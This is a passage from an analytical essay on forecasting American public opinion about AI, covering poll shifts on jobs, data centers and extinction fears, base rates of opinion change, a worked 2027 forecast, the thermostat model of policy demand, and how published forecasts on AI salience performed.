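| Jobs, 2025–26 | Dario Amodei and other executives | Beginners had trouble finding work | The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose 14 points | No sign of a fall by June 2026 |
| Data centers, 2025–26 | Residents, then politicians; President Trump was in favor of building | New projects, higher power bills | Opposition to a local one rose 39 points in 13 months | Still rising in August 2026 |
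| Insider warnings, September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Amodei | The Hugging Face break-in | The share calling AI's advance too quick rose 8 points from July, but the later poll covered only registered voters | Unknown after October 5 |
| Trump's dismissal, September 2026 | Trump | The insider warnings, the midterm campaign | The party gap on AI's pace grew from 12 points in July to 23 in October | Unknown after October 5 |
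| Elites, 2022–26 | Scientists and campaigners, often in private meetings | Rapid technical progress | More than 125 British lawmakers backed a statement on extinction; AI researchers' estimates of the danger did not rise in 2023 | Lawmakers were still signing in July 2026 |

The figures on AI's pace start from July rather than May because the July poll, like October's, apparently let people say they didn't know. In July, YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 11% chose none of the three answers about pace. If we leave the undecided out of both polls, the 8-point rise shrinks to about 5 points (from 71% to 76%), and some of that comes from polling only registered voters. So the September warnings may have changed views of AI's pace, but probably only slightly.

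Between the July poll and October, the share saying "too quickly" rose from 68% to 82% among Democrats and from 56% to 59% among Republicans. Republicans therefore didn't become less worried about the pace of AI after Trump called the danger a hoax. Their worry might have risen more if he had kept quiet, but the gap between the parties grew mostly because Democrats became more worried.

### Patterns and exceptions

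Opinion changed most on data centers and jobs, which affect people's daily lives. These changes were larger than those that followed most warnings about extinction, and they have lasted at least until the latest polls. The one warning followed by a big rise in general concern came while millions of people were trying chatbots for the first time. No case shows a famous person detectably raising general concern without favorable circumstances.

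Warnings seem to affect opinions about their specific subject more than broader attitudes. After September, more people said AI was advancing too quickly, but the share expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives stayed about the same. National totals can also hide large changes in opposite directions, as when general concern rose among young adults and fell among people aged 50 to 64.

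Some results don't fit this pattern. Fear of extinction rose 6 points between March and June 2025, although no warning that spring was as prominent as those of 2023. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of event that should frighten people, but expectations of harm in daily life didn't rise after it. The biggest change, on data centers, was about as large among people who had never lived near one. A forecaster who looked only at what prominent people said, or only at conditions, would have missed at least one of these results.

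### How often public opinion changes

Most of the time, opinion hardly changes. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, examined 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once since 1935. On 58% of them, opinion changed by less than 6 points, the threshold they used to be reasonably sure a change wasn't sampling error.

They found 556 significant changes. Of these, 44% were smaller than 10 points, which leaves about 311 of 10 points or more, so at most 28% of the questions ever had a change that large. Changes of around 20 points or more made up 13% of the total and were usually spread over many years. The 14-point rise in concern about AI within eight months was therefore very unusual.

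Reversals were rarer still. Only 31 of the 173 questions that pollsters asked often enough to detect a reversal showed opinion moving significantly one way and then back within a few years. After a jump, the best guess is that opinion will stay near its new level, as general concern about AI did after 2023. But the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025 and then rose back to about where it started, according to Gallup (2026).

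These base rates probably understate how much opinion on AI can move. Barabas argues in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability* that the 6-point cutoff counts some real changes as stability, because a change of 2 points can be significant when opinion is split 90 to 10. That matters for questions on which only a few percent of people name AI. *The Rational Public?*, which tested Canadian opinion from 1941 to 2001, found that it was about as stable as opinion in the United States, but more stable on salient issues. AI has low salience, and people have had only a few years to form a view of it.

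Page and Shapiro could trace nearly all of the 556 changes to social trends, major events or news reports, but it is much easier to find a cause after opinion has moved than to forecast the move. Almost every month of 2026 had an alarming AI story that could have been used to explain a shift in opinion.

### A forecasting procedure

The cases and the base rates suggest five steps:

1. Write down the exact question, the answer options, the pollster, who will answer and when.
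2. Start from the latest reading, and list every past change on the same question.
3. Adjust for conditions that have changed since that reading, in proportion to how many people they affect.
4. Add the effect of any major statement expected before the poll.
5. Set a range that allows for sampling error and for a small chance of a large jump.

The first step can matter more than the rest. YouGov (2026) found on May 9–11 that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, though nothing had happened in between to calm people down. The three answers added up to 100% in the first poll but 88% in the second, presumably because people could now say they weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, the worried share had risen from 71% to 74%. A correct forecast of rising worry would therefore have been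 scored as wrong on the published figures.

In the third step, the forecaster should weight a change in conditions by the size of the group it affects. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of American adults. If a bad year for graduate hiring raised their concern by another 8 points and nobody else's changed, the national figure would rise by only 1.6 points. The forecaster should also look for groups whose opinion is moving the other way.

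The effect of a statement, in percentage points, is

share who hear it × change among those who hear it × share of the effect left when the poll takes place.

The past changes from the second step already include the effects of a typical year's warnings about AI, so the fourth step should cover only statements that are more prominent than usual. Otherwise the forecaster counts the same influence twice.

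### A worked example for 2027

Suppose Pew Research Center asks its question about concern and excitement again in June 2027. The latest reading is 52%, and the past yearly changes were +1, +14, −1, −1 and +2 percentage points.

The simplest forecast is no change, or 52%. From 2023 to 2026, that method would have missed by 14, 1, 1 and 2 points, an average of 4.5. Projecting the average of all earlier changes each year would have done worse, missing by 7.1 points on average, mainly because the 2023 jump would have led to forecasts of further rises that didn't happen.

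Now add a major warning in the spring of 2027. Assume that 60% of adults hear it, that it raises concern by 5 points among them, and that 30% of the effect is left by June. The 30% is lower than the half that remained a month after people read an op-ed, because the poll may come several months after the warning. The effect is

0.60 × 5 × 0.30 = 0.9 points,

which makes the forecast 52.9%, or 53% after rounding. All three inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real warning about AI. The table changes one at a time and leaves the other two alone.

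| Input changed | Low value | Effect | High value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who hear the warning (60%) | 30% | 0.45 points | 90% | 1.35 points |
| Change among those who hear it (5 points) | 2 points | 0.36 points | 10 points | 1.8 points |
| Share of the effect left (30%) | 10% | 0.3 points | 100% | 3 points |

Two random samples of 5,000 people can differ by about 2 points by chance. Only the last cell, which describes a poll taken before any of the effect has faded, is clearly larger than that. With the highest reach and the strongest persuasion, the effect is 9 points at first, but only 2.7 by June if 30% of it remains. The timing of the poll can therefore matter more than the speaker's fame.

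The arithmetic assumes that people respond separately. It has no room for a cascade, or for a year like 2023, in which new products and warnings may have strengthened each other. Those possibilities belong in the range. In the four quiet years, the reading changed by 2 points at most. Four years is a short record, so a standard deviation of 2 points around 52.9% is a safer allowance than the record alone would suggest. A further 10% chance of a large jump, with 8 of those 10 points going to a rise and 2 to a fall, gives:

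- an 83% chance of a reading from 50% to 56%
- an 11% chance of 57% or more
- a 6% chance of 49% or less.

The 10% estimate is a judgment. One jump in five years would suggest 20% a year, but the long record of American opinion suggests a lower rate. A forecaster who expects AI to change daily life in 2027 as suddenly as ChatGPT did could reasonably double the estimate.

### When opinion turns against policy

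Questions about what the government should do need one more adjustment. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compare the public to a thermostat. A person in a cold room asks for more heat, and stops asking once the room is warm. In the same way, when government does more about an issue, fewer people want it to do more still. In symbols,

*R* = *P*\* − *P*,

where *P*\* is how much policy the public wants, *P* is how much it thinks it has, and *R* is its appetite for more.

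Suppose the public wants regulation of AI at 70 on a scale of 100 and thinks the current level is 20, so *R* is 50. If Congress passes a law that raises the level to 60, *R* falls to 10. If the law raises it to 80, *R* is −10, and the public wants less regulation. The public's ideal level and its fear of AI may not have changed.

After a major AI law, then, a forecaster should expect a fall in the share of Americans who think the government has done too little, which was 68% in the Annenberg surveys. Journalists would probably call this a backlash or a sign that the fear had faded. The question about concern and excitement would be a better guide to public concern, because people can answer it without comparing policy with what they want.

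People can respond like this only if they notice that policy has changed. The Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left?* describes evidence from Soroka and Wlezien that television and newspapers give a good signal of where policy is heading, and that the whole public adjusts, not only the best informed. Much of that evidence concerns government spending, which is easier to follow than a testing rule for AI models.

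It is also unclear whether the thermostat applies to AI. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* argues that it works for partisan issues, where people expect different policies depending on which party is in power, but not for nonpartisan issues, where a change of party gives them nothing to react to. The evidence on AI is mixed. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. But confidence in regulators seems to depend on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that by February 2026 the parties had reversed positions, with Democrats more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

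A change in which party controls Congress may not be enough to reduce demand for AI rules, but a law that people hear about probably would be.

### Salience, the party gap and elites

Salience is normally lower and steadier than fear, but it can rise much faster. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In August and September 2026, 1% named computers or technology, up from less than 1% between May and July. In September, 1% also named the environment, including climate change, after decades of warnings from scientists. But the share naming economic problems rose from 31% in November 2007 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. When The Argument discussed what could make AI salient, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that the answer was "a crisis".

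An issue's rank and its trend can also give opposite impressions. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

A reasonable forecast for Gallup's January 2028 poll is a 70% chance that technology gets 3% or less, a 15% chance of 4% to 9%, and a 15% chance of 10% or more. The last probability is high for a category that has only just reached 1%, because AI could plausibly cause a crisis by then. But even mass layoffs might not raise technology's share, because someone who has lost a job to AI may answer "unemployment", which Gallup counts as an economic problem.

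The party gap can jump while the national total stays the same. On the question about AI advancing too quickly, the gap was 5 points at the start of June, 12 in July and 23 in October. Each change was partly noise, since a poll of this size reaches only a few hundred supporters of each party. A sensible central forecast for June 2027 is 20 points, with a range from 10 to 30. Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends mostly on what party leaders do. Trump's softer tone on guardrails could narrow it, while a party-line vote in Congress would probably widen it. Some Democrats are already giving their voters a clear cue. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland calls for pumping "the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and testing.

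Forecasting elite positions requires a different method because a few people can change them in an afternoon, as Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk did. Extrapolating from a count works when individuals decide separately. If ControlAI keeps adding two or three British lawmakers a month, it will have about 155 supporters by the end of July 2027. But if a party leader adopted the position, hundreds of legislators might follow within a week, and that forecast would be far too low. It is better to estimate the chance of that decision separately than to adjust the trend for it.

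Forecasts of AI researchers' opinions need to treat timing and danger separately, because in 2023 researchers expected powerful AI much sooner than before but didn't raise their estimates of the danger. The technical progress of 2026 should lead them to expect it sooner still. A large rise in their risk estimates is less likely, though the summer's incidents make it more likely than it was in 2023.

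### How published forecasts have done

Few people have published forecasts of opinion on AI, and even fewer of those forecasts have resolved. The largest set comes from a survey AI Digest organized for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that 421 people predicted the average share of Americans, across several Gallup polls, who would call technology the country's most important problem by the end of the year.

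Two forecasting platforms hosted the same question, titled *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* on Metaculus and *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* on Manifold. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of a bet gives a probability. Manifold also hosted the markets *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2025, according to Gallup?* and *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*.

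| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% (median) | 0.625% |
| The same | Metaculus | 1.15% | 0.625% |
| The same | Manifold | 51% chance of more than 1% | 0.625% |
| Will more people say AI does more good than harm in 2025 than in 2024? | Manifold | 44% chance | No (12%, down from 13%) |
| Will at least 13% say so in 2026? | Manifold | 33% chance | No (about 9%) |

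The last result is an inference from the 2026 survey, in which 39% said AI did more harm than good and 52% said it did equal amounts of both, leaving about 9% for all other responses.

On the first question, a forecast that repeated the 2024 figure of 0.45% would have missed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Metaculus missed by 0.5 and the median survey respondent by 1.4. Yes-or-no forecasts are often graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that didn't happen counts as 0. Lower is better. The two Manifold forecasts score 0.19 (0.44²) and 0.11 (0.33²), both better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But these were tiny markets whose prices changed over time, and two results are too few to establish whether Manifold forecasts such questions well.

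All of these forecasts overestimated the change. The AI Digest survey respondents weren't poor forecasters in general, since their median predictions were close on several tests of AI ability. But people who find AI alarming can easily assume that everyone else is about to notice, and three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI reports that some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and safety worries to make public attention spike.

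The open forecasts may contain the same mistake. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* gives an estimate of 11.7% for January 2028 in one snapshot and 19.3% in another (2025). Even the lower figure would put technology about level with inflation and immigration in September 2026. That is possible given how quickly AI is improving, but it would require a change in salience that years of warnings haven't produced.

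Manifold prices also imply a 50% chance that AI will be one of voters' top three issues in 2028, in a market that doesn't depend on Gallup, and a 51% chance that it will rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's poll. The second prediction is far easier to fulfill, because abortion and technology were both at 1% in September 2026.

### What should change a forecaster's mind

Some results would be surprising enough to justify changing the procedure itself:

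- General concern rises by 5 points or more within two weeks of a speech, in a month with no new product, incident or wave of layoffs, and the rise is still there three months later. This would be the first good evidence that one speaker can cause a lasting shift, and the illustrative 5 points and 30% would both be too low.
- Technology reaches 3% in Gallup's poll two months in a row. From a base of 1%, that would be hard to attribute to chance, and past stability would no longer be a good guide to salience.
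- Fear of extinction in the spring of 2027 is as high as it was in September 2026. Persuasion experiments suggest that the short-lived part of the effect should have gone by then, so either the warnings lasted unusually well or something else was keeping the fear up.
- Congress passes a well-publicized AI law and the demand for more regulation doesn't fall. The thermostat would then be a poor model for AI, perhaps because people see the technology advancing faster than the rules.
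- Workers whose employers replace staff with AI become no more worried than other workers who hear the same news. Forecasters should then give less weight to job losses and more to what people say about them.
- Republican leaders endorse a slowdown and Republican voters don't follow. That would suggest that voters had formed their own views of AI, and the party gap would be harder to predict from what leaders say.
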